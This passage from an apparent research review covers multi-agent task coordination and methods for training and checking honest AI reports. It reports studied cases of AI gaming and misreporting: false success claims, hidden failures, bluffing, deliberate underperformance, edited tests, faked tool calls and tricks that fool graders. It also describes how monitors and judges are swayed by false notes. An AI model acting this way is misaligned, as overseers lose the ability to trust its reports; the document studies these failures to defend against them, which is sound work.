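On the same tasks, reading the record accounted for 9% of GPT-6-Astra's total cost with two agents and 18% with four, but only 2% and 4% of Opus 5.5's. If every agent reads everything the others write, total reading grows with the square of the number of agents, so a fleet of hundreds would have to let agents search the announcements by topic.

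A claim goes further than an announcement by giving one agent the exclusive right to a task. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents claim tasks by adding text files to a shared Git repository. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git forced the second to pick another. This worked well while there were many separate failing tests. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was in effect a single task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with an established compiler and only the rest with the agents' compiler, so the agents ran into different bugs.

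Claims also miss duplicates with different names. In AutoScientists, two agents can never take the same entry from a queue, but each team has its own queue, and entries in different queues can describe the same experiment. This is probably how teams that couldn't comment on proposals came to repeat one another's work.

Agents may also fail to give up a task they have claimed. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes an experiment at the software company Cursor in which agents chose tasks from a shared file and had to lock the file before changing it. Some held the lock too long, forgot to release it or crashed while holding it, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Much of the waiting happened because one lock covered the whole file. A database like the one Martin and colleagues gave their Fermat fleet can lock a single entry instead, but a crashed agent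 can still leave its task blocked.

The usual solution is to let claims expire. If they expire too soon, a second agent starts while the first is still working, and if they last too long, an abandoned task sits idle. DELM avoids some of this guesswork because the software that runs the agents records whether each one is still active. If a task's owner has stopped, any agent that needs the result can build it, using whatever the owner had shared. An active agent can still be stuck, so it would be sensible to make owners renew their claims with a line on what has changed.

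Cursor eventually moved to assignment, with planners that create tasks and workers that only carry them out. Zhang and colleagues' system also works this way. An agent called the Advisor reads the results from every line of work and gives each worker a specific experiment. When the researchers withheld three different assignments, all three workers added the same text-decoding feature, and none improved the score. In each of two further runs, all three workers again chose the same feature. The Advisor avoided these collisions using less than 0.6% of the system's tokens.

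Assignment depends on the lead dividing the work well and keeping up with it. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that an early version that planned everything in advance moved at the pace of its slowest worker and adapted poorly to new problems. Mao and colleagues found that helpers in Codex and Claude Code repeated parts of the same investigation because they had no information about each other. Even helpers with separate tasks must each learn the project's conventions, a repeated effort that *SquidAgent* (2026) calls "re-exploration cost".

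Agents can also exchange results at fixed points. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which workers read one another's conclusions at the start of a research cycle and publish their own at the end. Workers that begin with the same conclusions may choose the same experiment, and they won't find out until they have finished it. Shorter cycles would reveal the overlap sooner but require more reading. The fixed schedule makes reports easier to interpret, because a reader can use a cycle's start time to work out which conclusions the worker had read.

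Preventing every collision may take more work than it saves. In Cursor's later design, several agents sometimes change the same code, and Lin's team accepts this because preventing it would complicate the system. That is reasonable for small edits that take minutes, but an experiment that takes days is well worth claiming first.

### What a separate search can reveal

Some overlap is useful because it shows what a fleet has missed. In August 2026, Anthropic compared two ways of searching open-source software for security flaws. In one, a swarm of 45 agents shared a forum and could look anywhere in 15 projects. These agents reviewed one another's findings, and an arbiter agent decided whether each flaw was valid and new. In the other, each agent worked independently and searched a part of the code that the researchers had chosen.

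With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Only 12 flaws were in both sets. About half of the swarm's flaws were outside the core directories where the independent agents were told to look. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The searches also differed in their budgets and review procedures, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of sharing.

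The independent agents found nine flaws that the swarm had missed. The swarm found about ten flaws per million tokens at a roughly constant rate, so with the independent agents' token budget it would probably have found more than 60 additional flaws. If the aim is only to find as many flaws as possible, the swarm is the better use of tokens.

The separate search is more valuable as a test of coverage. The swarm found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, or 57%. If those 21 are typical, the swarm missed about two in five of the flaws in the directories those agents searched. It probably missed more, since both searches are more likely to find the easy flaws. With Claude Opus 4.8, the swarm found only 3 of the 14 flaws that the independent agents found.

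A fleet could get such an estimate by having a few agents work without access to the shared store. These agents would have to say so in their reports, or the lead might dismiss the overlap as waste. The estimate would still miss whatever all copies of the model tend to overlook.

### Counting progress once

In the CORAL case, the four gains over the starting versions add up to 2.74 points, but the best program improved by only 1.37, from 8.42 to 9.79. A lead that added up the reported gains would think the team had made twice as much progress as it had.

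A worker can reasonably compare a version with its own starting point. Zhang and colleagues' system keeps a worker's improvements even when the worker's program trails the overall best, because a new approach may need time to mature. The system tracks the overall best separately. A report should likewise give the gains over both the starting version and the best version at the time of submission, and the lead should count only the second gain as progress for the fleet.

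For results such as lemmas or bugs, the lead should count distinct items. Anthropic's two searches with Mythos Preview found 275 different flaws between them, not 287. Someone has to decide whether two findings are the same, and within the swarm that was part of the arbiter's job.

An agent can't add up the gains from changes that partly overlap. Suppose one agent makes a program 10% faster and another makes it 8% faster, both by removing some of the same delay. The two changes together may save little more time than the first alone. Before reporting a total, an agent should merge the changes and measure the result.

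A repeated result should be recorded as evidence for the original, but it should count for less the more the two have in common. In DELM, every agent submits its own complete solution, but much of it may come from other agents' files. Mao and colleagues found that accuracy with GPT-6-Astra and Opus 5.5 was usually lower with four agents than with two, and they note that a defect in one shared part can affect several submissions. Four matching solutions may therefore count as only one confirmation, and the lead can tell only if each report lists the files that agent imported.

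## Training agents to report failure and doubt

A useful report often contains things that make its author's work look worse, such as a failed approach, a repeated result or a shaky estimate. Telling models to report these things helps, but the models that Guo and colleagues tested still left out many of their failures, so developers have also tried changing what training rewards.

### Tasks that nobody can finish

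After o3 had made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI gave its successor practice at failing. In its system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), OpenAI describes setting the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. There were three kinds:

- coding tasks with an obstacle that the agent couldn't remove, such as missing network access or a job far too large to do
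- questions that required a tool such as a web browser, which OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes
- requests with an essential part removed, such as a question about an image that wasn't there.

Rewarding agents for admitting failure can make them give up too early, but an agent that gives up on an impossible task misses no chance of success. Because the developer planted the obstacle that makes the task impossible, a grader given a description of that obstacle can reject any claim of success.

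OpenAI compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3 on four tests:

| Test | Measure | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | Deceptive answers | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive answers | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing chart | Deceptive answers | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench (unanswerable questions) | Correct refusals to answer | 44% | 53% |

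The three large improvements are on tests that closely resemble the training tasks. The improvement on AbstentionBench, which other researchers designed, is much smaller. The table also compares two different models rather than one model with and without the training, so some of the gain may have causes other than the training.

OpenAI then used a monitor that reads the models' reasoning to look for deception in conversations representative of ordinary use. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On a separate set of test conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. A smaller share of the flags would be correct in ordinary use if deception is rarer there than in the test set.

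In an independent test, Guo and colleagues broke the tool for reading files, and GPT-5 did no better than average even though OpenAI had trained it on broken tools. The fixed answer format in many of their tasks may have overridden the training.

Smyth and colleagues point out that the GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after this change, gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. That doesn't show that the training failed. OverclaimBench didn't include o3, which might have done even worse, and GPT-5.6's other training could have weakened the effect.

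The OverclaimBench result does show that whatever honesty training GPT-5.6 received didn't carry over to work that an agent could have done but skipped. Nothing was broken in the benchmark, so an agent that had learned to report obstacles had none to report. Training agents to report obstacles is also hard to extend to skipped work, because rewarding an agent for admitting that it skipped 100 files also rewards it for skipping them.

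OpenAI has kept running the GPT-5 deception tests on later models. Its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking adds two deceptive behaviours that OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid citations. The original training tasks targeted neither.

### How much to pay for an honest answer

In real research, nobody knows in advance which tasks are impossible, so the size of each reward matters. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) works out when training makes a model honest and when it teaches the model to bluff.

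In their code experiments, a model reviews a short program. It can call the program correct, which earns a reward *b* with no check, or call it buggy and supply an input that makes it fail, which earns *r* if the input works. If the program is buggy, calling it correct is a bluff that always pays. Looking for the bug pays only with probability *p*, the model's success rate. Honest reporting should therefore survive when

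*pr* / *b* > 1.

The two code models started with success rates of about 0.7, so the threshold reward for a proven bug was roughly 1.4 times the reward for an unchecked "correct". Across seven sets of conditions covering logic, code and school mathematics, in no run above the threshold did the model end up abandoning honest answers. Well below it, models usually stopped looking for the harder answer almost entirely.

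The outcome is so extreme because a model improves only at what it still attempts. On one logic task with *pr*/*b* at 0.95, all four runs first moved towards bluffing, then recovered to between 68% and 85% honest answers because the model's success rate had risen. In four control runs, honest attempts were rewarded at random at the model's initial success rate, so improving didn't increase the reward, and all four collapsed. In one collapsed model, a simple classifier could still read the right answer from the model's internal state, so the model still had the information it had stopped reporting.

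Rewarding reports of failure too heavily also backfires. At a ratio of 2, both code models recognised correct programs about as often as before training. At 3, they labelled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. False bug reports received no reward, but the large rewards for finding real bugs pushed the models towards labelling everything buggy. In a fleet, the equivalent would be agents that report dead ends where there are none.

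Even a well-chosen reward can seem to fail at first. Runs with a reward just above the threshold bluffed more before they improved, and on code the share of honest answers fell nearly to zero. A developer who judged such a run early would probably abandon it. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a generous reward for the honest answer and lowering it once the model has improved. On a harder logic task, this kept three runs at least 67% honest, while runs that started with the lower reward reached at most 47%. All of these experiments used small models on short tasks.

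In the mathematics experiment, the unchecked answer is instead "I don't know", so a model rewarded too much for it stops trying to solve problems. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) addresses this in search agents by setting the reward separately for each question. The reward for refusing to answer is 1 − *p*\*, minus a penalty that rises if the model starts refusing too often. Here *p*\* is an adjusted estimate of the agent's chance of success, so without the penalty, refusing has the higher expected reward whenever *p*\* is below one half. This may suit factual searches, but it would lead a research agent to give up on almost every open problem.

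### Confessions

Another approach is to score a model's work separately from its report on that work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model that writes a second report, called a confession, after its answer. A system message asks for the confession, in which the model lists every stated or implied instruction and goal the answer should have met, analyses whether it met each one, and reports any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

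During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives more for admitting it.

The judge of a confession doesn't need to know what really happened. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why with an example. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating has a higher expected reward than honest work. The judge of the confession may be just as easy to fool, but confessing honestly still has the higher expected reward if the judge accepts true confessions more than 50% of the time. That should be easy to achieve, since a model that cheated can point to the line where it did so.

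OpenAI tested this by training a model against a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write texts with an exact number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words, and the judge caught fewer and fewer violations. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate until the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

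In its main experiment, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, hallucination and other misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, including those where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in a fifth of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those. Most failures to confess happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

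In January 2026, Barak and colleagues published a comparison of a model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. The training changed the confessions little when the model had behaved well, but after misbehaving, the trained model was more likely to state that it had failed an objective and less likely to say only that it was unsure.

This makes the confessions more useful, but it may not make the model more honest. A model that goes from "unsure" to "failed" may just have checked its work more carefully. OpenAI's tests also tempted the model to misbehave, but didn't necessarily give it a reason to hide the misbehaviour afterwards. A stronger test would apply the training to a model that already lies in its confessions and check whether the lying stops.

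Results got worse on one test, in which the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its release, to check whether it would deliberately answer badly. In its confessions, the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but left out the reason.

Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a monitor looking for various properties of a model's behaviour. In many cases, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the model's reasoning, though some of these tests didn't concern wrongdoing and so were poorly suited to confessions. They note that a model may answer a confession's questions honestly without mentioning problems that nobody thought to ask about. However, confessions still worked when the model had produced no written reasoning.

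Training a model to confess changes the same weights it uses to do its work, so it could in principle affect the model's other behaviour. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to report honestly. The adapter is switched off while the main model works, so training it can't make the main model worse at its job. This also means the training can't make the main model's ordinary reports more honest, so readers have to switch on the adapter to get an honest report.

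In a fleet, a lead can't confess to a gap that its helpers never mentioned, and confusion already causes most of the misses. It would also be hard to keep the rewards separate. If a lead reads a helper's confession and rejects the work, the confession has affected the result and any reward based on that result. Developers could hide confessions from the lead during training, but then the lead wouldn't learn to use them.

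### Rewards for accurate confidence

Doubt is easier to reward than failure when the agent states it as a number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and a confidence *s* between 0 and 1. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

*R* = *y* − (*s* − *y*)².

The second term is the Brier penalty, which is lowest on average when the model states its true chance of being right, *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

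They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions from a set of documents, some of which lacked the necessary information. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers:

| Training reward | Correct answers | Calibration error | Correct on other kinds of question | Calibration error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
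| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the new reward nearly eliminated the error with almost no loss of accuracy. On other kinds of question, it halved the error compared with ordinary training, but the remaining gap of 21 percentage points is still large. The model could also be highly confident in several answers that contradicted one another. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

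With the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. The correctness term prevents this only if it is large enough relative to the penalty. If the penalty counts double, an honest model with probability *p* of being correct has an expected reward of 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. On such questions, the model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns a reward of zero.

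Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models do learn this. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters under different rewards, and on one set of questions it gave these shares of correct answers:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
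| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus a logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some of these models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The training had caused this failure, but to a lead the answer would look like an honest report of it. On hard questions, the double penalty reduced the model's correct answers by more than half. The damage is also hard to predict, since the double penalty barely affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another.

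Tan and colleagues give three conditions for a safe reward. Higher confidence must raise the reward for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one. A model must earn the highest expected reward by stating its true probability of being right, and an honest model's expected reward must rise with that probability. The formula in *Beyond Binary Rewards* meets all three conditions.

Even a safe formula may give too little reason to try when success is unlikely. At a 10% chance of success, an honest agent expects *p*² = 0.01, while one that fails on purpose and states 0% gets 0. If a long attempt carries a penalty of more than 0.01, giving up pays better. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, widen this gap with a reward designed for agents that use tools:

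- 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − *s*)²) for a right answer
- −β₂*s*² for a wrong answer.

A right answer now always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. With both weights set to 1, an honest agent with a chance *p* of being right expects a reward of *p* + *p*², or 0.11 when *p* is 10%. The weights need to be equal because if β₁ is twice β₂, an agent with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 67% confidence.

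Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with rewards that combine accuracy and confidence, which reduced their calibration error by up to 68%. With the formula above, accuracy stayed close to that of agents trained for correctness alone. The improvement in calibration carried over from a local copy of Wikipedia to noisier web searches. These agents had 3 to 7 billion parameters and answered short factual questions, a very different task from research that takes days.

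They also found that the type of tool matters. On questions that a small model got wrong, its average confidence rose from 86% without tools to 97% after training with a search tool. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell from 97% to 87% after training with a tool for running code. Search results can seem to support a wrong answer, whereas code often fails visibly. A lead should therefore probably adjust stated confidence differently for helpers that read sources and those that run code.

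All these rewards need a grader that has the right answer. If the grader accepts some wrong answers, the agent learns to predict whether the grader will pass its answer, not whether the answer is right. An agent that is right 10% of the time, with a grader that passes 20% of its wrong answers, gets the highest reward by stating 28% confidence. The grader also can't score a claim like "this route probably won't work" until somebody has found out whether the route works.

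### Graders that read the transcript

A grader can score an agent's claims about its own actions without having the answer to the research problem, if it can compare those claims with the transcript. Smyth and colleagues contrast WebRL, which trains web agents with a grader that inspects the whole attempt but returns one score, with AgentPRM, which gives feedback on individual steps. Scoring the report separately would keep good work from making up for a false sentence in it.

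Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, software that picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the transcript, and returns a verdict with its evidence. They suggest using these verdicts as training feedback but haven't trained an agent with them.

If an agent is rewarded for the share of its claims that the grader judges to be supported by the transcript, it can get the top score with one trivially true sentence. If it is rewarded for the number of supported claims, it will pad its reports. The grader also needs a list of what the report should have covered, such as every assigned file or lemma. For file reviews, the program behind OverclaimBench could supply this list.

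The agent may then learn to satisfy the program. OverclaimBench counts a file as touched after just one line, so an agent trained on that rule could print one line from each file and truthfully say it had opened them all. The rule works for measuring agents that have never trained on it, but it would be a poor reward.

Models have already learned similar tricks in two projects that Yang and colleagues cite. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict tool outputs began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. In SALMON, an assistant added notes to its answers saying that they were helpful or perfect.

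Coding agents also tamper with the tests themselves. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a training system in which agents, before the developers added defences, looked through the project's version history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases and edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4%. The developers then hid the history and withheld the tests until the agent had finished. Some agents have also faked tool calls in their transcripts, so software that the agent can't alter should record the commands and results.

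A broken environment can also make an honest report score poorly. Sometimes a project in *LEGO-RL* wouldn't build, so no agent could have completed the task. *LEGO-RL* reported these cases as setup failures instead of giving them zero reward. Otherwise, an agent that correctly said "the project won't build" would have scored no better than one that had done nothing.

The case for letting graders also read the agent's private reasoning is less clear. The reasoning may reveal deception that the actions don't, but Barak and colleagues consider it informative partly because training doesn't directly reward or penalize it. If a grader punished agents for writing "I skipped the test", the agents might stop writing it and still skip the test. A cautious developer could score reports only against actions and tool results, and keep the reasoning for separate audits.

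The choice of training tasks matters as much as the grader. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in training went on to misbehave in many other ways. Standard safety training based on human feedback removed the misbehaviour in chat-like tests but not in agentic ones. A developer that trains and tests honesty only in conversation could therefore miss the problem. Barak and colleagues propose adding confession training to all of a model's ordinary training tasks, including agentic ones, because it doesn't need labels for what really happened.

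### Giving the job to another agent

An agent rewarded for success has little reason to record its failures well, which is one argument for a separate curator like the one Wang proposes. Wang's experiments used a prompted curator that had not been trained for the role, so how to reward it is still an open question.

Rewarding agents for each failure they record would probably produce too many records, much as Bottman and Oblomkov's models began to report bugs in correct programs. Rewarding records that match the transcript is safer, but an accurate record can still be useless. Ideally, the reward would measure whether later agents do better with the record, but that signal is weak. If a record raises an agent's chance of solving a task from 32% to 37%, as one may have done in Wang's tests, detecting the difference at two standard errors would take about 650 attempts with the record and 650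 without it. Developers could use accuracy as the everyday reward and test usefulness only on a sample of records.

A curator also knows less than the agent that did the work. A confessing model still has access to its internal state from the original attempt, which Barak and colleagues think may help it report things it never wrote down. The agent could confess, and the curator could check the confession against the files.

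None of the studies described here tested its method by training a team of agents. OpenAI trained individual models on impossible tasks and confessions, the confidence-reward studies trained models or search agents working alone, and Yang and colleagues' detector and Wang's curator haven't been used in training. Confidence rewards would be the easiest to extend to a fleet whose results a program can check, because each helper's claim can be scored separately from the team's result.

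Impossible tasks would also be fairly easy to adapt. A developer could give one helper a broken tool, reward it for reporting the problem, and reward the lead for including the problem in its own report. This would train the step where leads most often fail to mention a gap, and the developer would know exactly what the final report should include.

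## Checking reports against the record

Training can make false reports rarer, but a lead still has to find the ones that remain. The strongest checks examine the work itself, such as files, databases and test results, or run a proof checker in mathematics. Comparing a report with the transcript is weaker, because it shows what the agent did but not whether the result is right. Asking a model to judge only the report is weaker still.

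### The state of the work

One developer ran browser agents 160 times on four small web tasks, using the models Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b. After each run, a program compared the page with a success condition that the developer had set beforehand and hidden from the agent. In 91 runs the agent failed but claimed success, and five more runs hit the step limit before the agent reached a conclusion. No agent admitted a failure, so a lead who read only the reports would have seen none.

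Agents don't always report false successes. When the developer cut off the session halfway through a login task, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. Both models passed the ordinary login task every time, and 77 of the 91 false successes came from two of the other tasks. It was a small experiment by one person, so the rates may not hold elsewhere.

This kind of check is unreliable if the test itself is faulty. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes an agent that wrote its own scoring code for a contest to predict which chatbot people would prefer. The code compared text labels with numbers, which caused a standard library function to return a perfect score for any predictions. The search then ranked this unremarkable program as its best candidate. *AIRA_2* therefore keeps scoring out of the agent's control.

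People who check reports make mistakes too. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) rechecked ten announcements on AITRAP, a platform with 19 agents that they help to run. Each announcement claimed a fix in a particular file. Lei and Lei confirmed six and conclude that 40% of the claims failed, but none of the other four fixes is clearly missing. Two were in a different file and one was in a different directory. The fourth was apparently a checking error, since the code does exist where they searched and they can't reproduce their negative verdict.

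Lei and Lei also tested whether each file had changed after its announcement. An agent that finished a fix before announcing it would fail that test. A fleet should test its automatic checks on a few cases with known answers before trusting them on a thousand reports.

### What a proof checker leaves open

If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its stated assumptions, so nobody has to trust the agent's account of it. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

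Lean can't fully confirm an agent's account of the routes it abandoned. Suppose an agent reports that it spent three hours on an averaging argument and gave up because a bound wasn't uniform. There is no finished proof to check. Lean could check part of the report if the agent formalized it, such as a counterexample to the lemma the argument needed. But it couldn't confirm that the agent spent three hours on the route, or that a weaker lemma wouldn't have been enough.

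Agents may claim impossibility too rarely on tasks where the claim can be checked formally. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave agents planning tasks, some of which had no solution. The agents recognised that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts, 13 of them on a single task. They wrongly declared a solvable task unsolvable in just 1 of 1,440 attempts. The research agent that argued, after six weak tests, that no detector could exist made the opposite mistake, so a lead can't assume that agents' errors about feasibility are all of one kind.

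### Comparing the report with the transcript

An agent can do a job badly and still reach the correct final state. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk where an agent can refund the right amount without first checking that the customer is eligible. The customer gets the same reply either way, and the missing check is visible only in the transcript.

Mohammadi tested judges on 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, each made by planting one fault in a correct run. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A model with 14 billion parameters that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. It could not tell the two apart because the text it read was identical.

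The same model then received all the steps and an instruction to check each one. It flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs. A smaller model with the same instruction flagged 99% of all the faulty runs, but it also flagged every correct one. A lead that measured only how many faults an auditor caught would have rated the smaller model highly and missed its false alarms.

The larger model checked the agent's actions but could still miss a false statement in its final message. One kind of fault was an invented promise in that message. Of the four promises used, the model flagged one every time, but it flagged the other three in only one of 42 cases combined. An auditor therefore needs to check the actions and then, separately, compare each sentence of the report with them.

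That comparison has to confirm that each number in the report appears in the log and belongs to the run and measure the agent names. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) separates invented numbers from misattributed ones, which an experiment produced but the agent reports for the wrong run or measure. An auditor who only searches the log for a misattributed "0.91" will find it and may pass the claim.

Comparing a report with the transcript also can't show that faithfully reported work is correct. The comparison depends on a complete log that the agent can't alter.

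### Why model judges accept false success

A judge that has the transcript can still misjudge a report if it gives more weight to the agent's tone. Advani tested five models as judges of customer-service runs from tau2-bench, most often with the full transcript. No judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 under any of five prompts, where AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Telling the judges exactly what the task required didn't help.

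The judges relied on confident closing language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs with phrases such as "successfully processed" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than runs that admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. When they compared two failed runs, one with a false claim and one with an admission, they rated the admission as more suspicious in 70% to 82% of pairs. Training agents with these judges would penalise honesty.

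In the AppWorld runs, the agents wrote no closing message, so Advani showed the judges the sequence of calls to the apps. The judges mistook long, complex sequences for completed tasks, even when the agent had only read data and changed nothing. The best AUROC was 0.54, but this is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because every run had failed and the judges had to separate false claims from admissions. A judge that recognized every failure would have rejected all the runs equally and scored 0.5.

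A simple classifier based on word statistics had a higher AUROC than the judges on tau2-bench, at about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. AUROC is a fairer comparison here than the share of false successes found by flagging 10% of runs, which Advani reports as 72% for the classifier and 13% for the best judge. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and about 45% of the judge's, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs would have caught only about 22% of the false successes in its set.

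The classifier takes about a millisecond per run, so a lead could use it to sort a thousand reports. But it needs to be trained on examples from the same kind of work. It scored below 0.70 when trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse.

The judges in Advani's study were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models are better at this. Judges also no longer have to rely only on the text they are given. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that use tools to inspect files, databases and live web pages, which a text-only judge can't observe.

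Tools help judges, but a false claim about the result can still sway them. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools and the agent's full transcript, then added one false sentence saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, this overturned up to 40% of the verdicts judges had otherwise got right. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved, as the task required, but still failed the run because of the expert's supposed verdict.

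In between 67% and 75% of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The longer these two judges worked, the more often the note changed their verdict, though the correlation was weak. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted they had "only skimmed" the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

False notes claiming failure did more damage than false notes claiming success in four of the five sets of tasks. This matters for a fleet that keeps records of dead ends, because an auditor who reads "this approach failed" may reject an attempt that worked. The simple countermeasures Brown and colleagues tried reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A lead could have each auditor inspect the files and write down a finding before it sees any other verdict, including the one in the agent's own report.

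### FaithDetector and LEDGER

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, compares each claim in a report with the transcript up to that point. It uses the categories of error they had found in real reports to guide its search. For example, it checks whether a successful test was run on the version that the report describes.

For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The test used 409 reports on real software projects:

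| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector scored about 13 percentage points higher than the simple request, but the simple request still scored fairly well. This suggests that some of the progress since Advani's judges comes from better models, though the tests differ too much to say how much.

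One report described a list with "infinite scroll", although the user had to click a button to load more items. FaithDetector flagged this error, which the simple request had missed. In another case, an agent said that installing some packages had created a lock file. The transcript showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation succeeded. The researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards.

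All the reports came from public projects. The researchers who designed FaithDetector also labelled the claims, and they acknowledge that the labels may share some of the detector's errors. Its precision would also fall in a fleet that made fewer unfaithful claims. FaithDetector's error rates imply that about a fifth of the test claims were unfaithful. If only 2% were, the same error rates would make more than half of its flags false alarms.

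*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that helps a person trace an agent's claim back to its evidence. The software runs alongside the agent and copies its transcript unchanged. Another model then groups the recorded actions into steps and phases, and links them with labels such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start at the final claim, follow the links to the file or test behind it, and open the original record.

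In one of the two examples, an agent added a function to a Python library and ran tests that passed. Later it thought of a case the function didn't handle, added a fix and wrote another test. The final report mentioned one passing run, but the graph showed which test covered which behaviour. The same kind of graph could show a lead whether a reported dead end is based on one failed command or several different attempts.

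The links are a model's interpretation and can be wrong, which is why LEDGER keeps the original records available. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the links are, or whether reviewers find more errors with them. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from a different system. Auditing agents checked 50 claims from each of three research systems and were more accurate on the system that kept detailed records of where its results came from. The smaller auditing models benefited most, but that system's developers ran the test.

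### Reading the model's internal state

A monitor can also look for warning signs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) collected 3,210 runs from three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. In 940 of them, the agent falsely reported that it had completed the task. Most of the failures came from the tasks Guo and colleagues had designed with broken tools and missing files.

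MCAIR combines the activations from the first step, a few recent steps and the current step. A simple classifier turns these into a risk score. On held-out tasks, the classifier's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best model judge on each set of runs. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, so stronger judges might narrow the gap.

The risk score was often high before the agent had written its report, so MCAIR could intervene in time. When the score exceeded 0.5, MCAIR instructed the agent to review its evidence and disclose any failed access or substitute source. When Qwen3-8B was prompted not to give up, this intervention reduced its rate of false reports from 80.9% to 19.7%. When it was already prompted to be honest, the rate fell from 33.1% to 9.8%. The average reduction across two models and three prompts was 40.6 percentage points.

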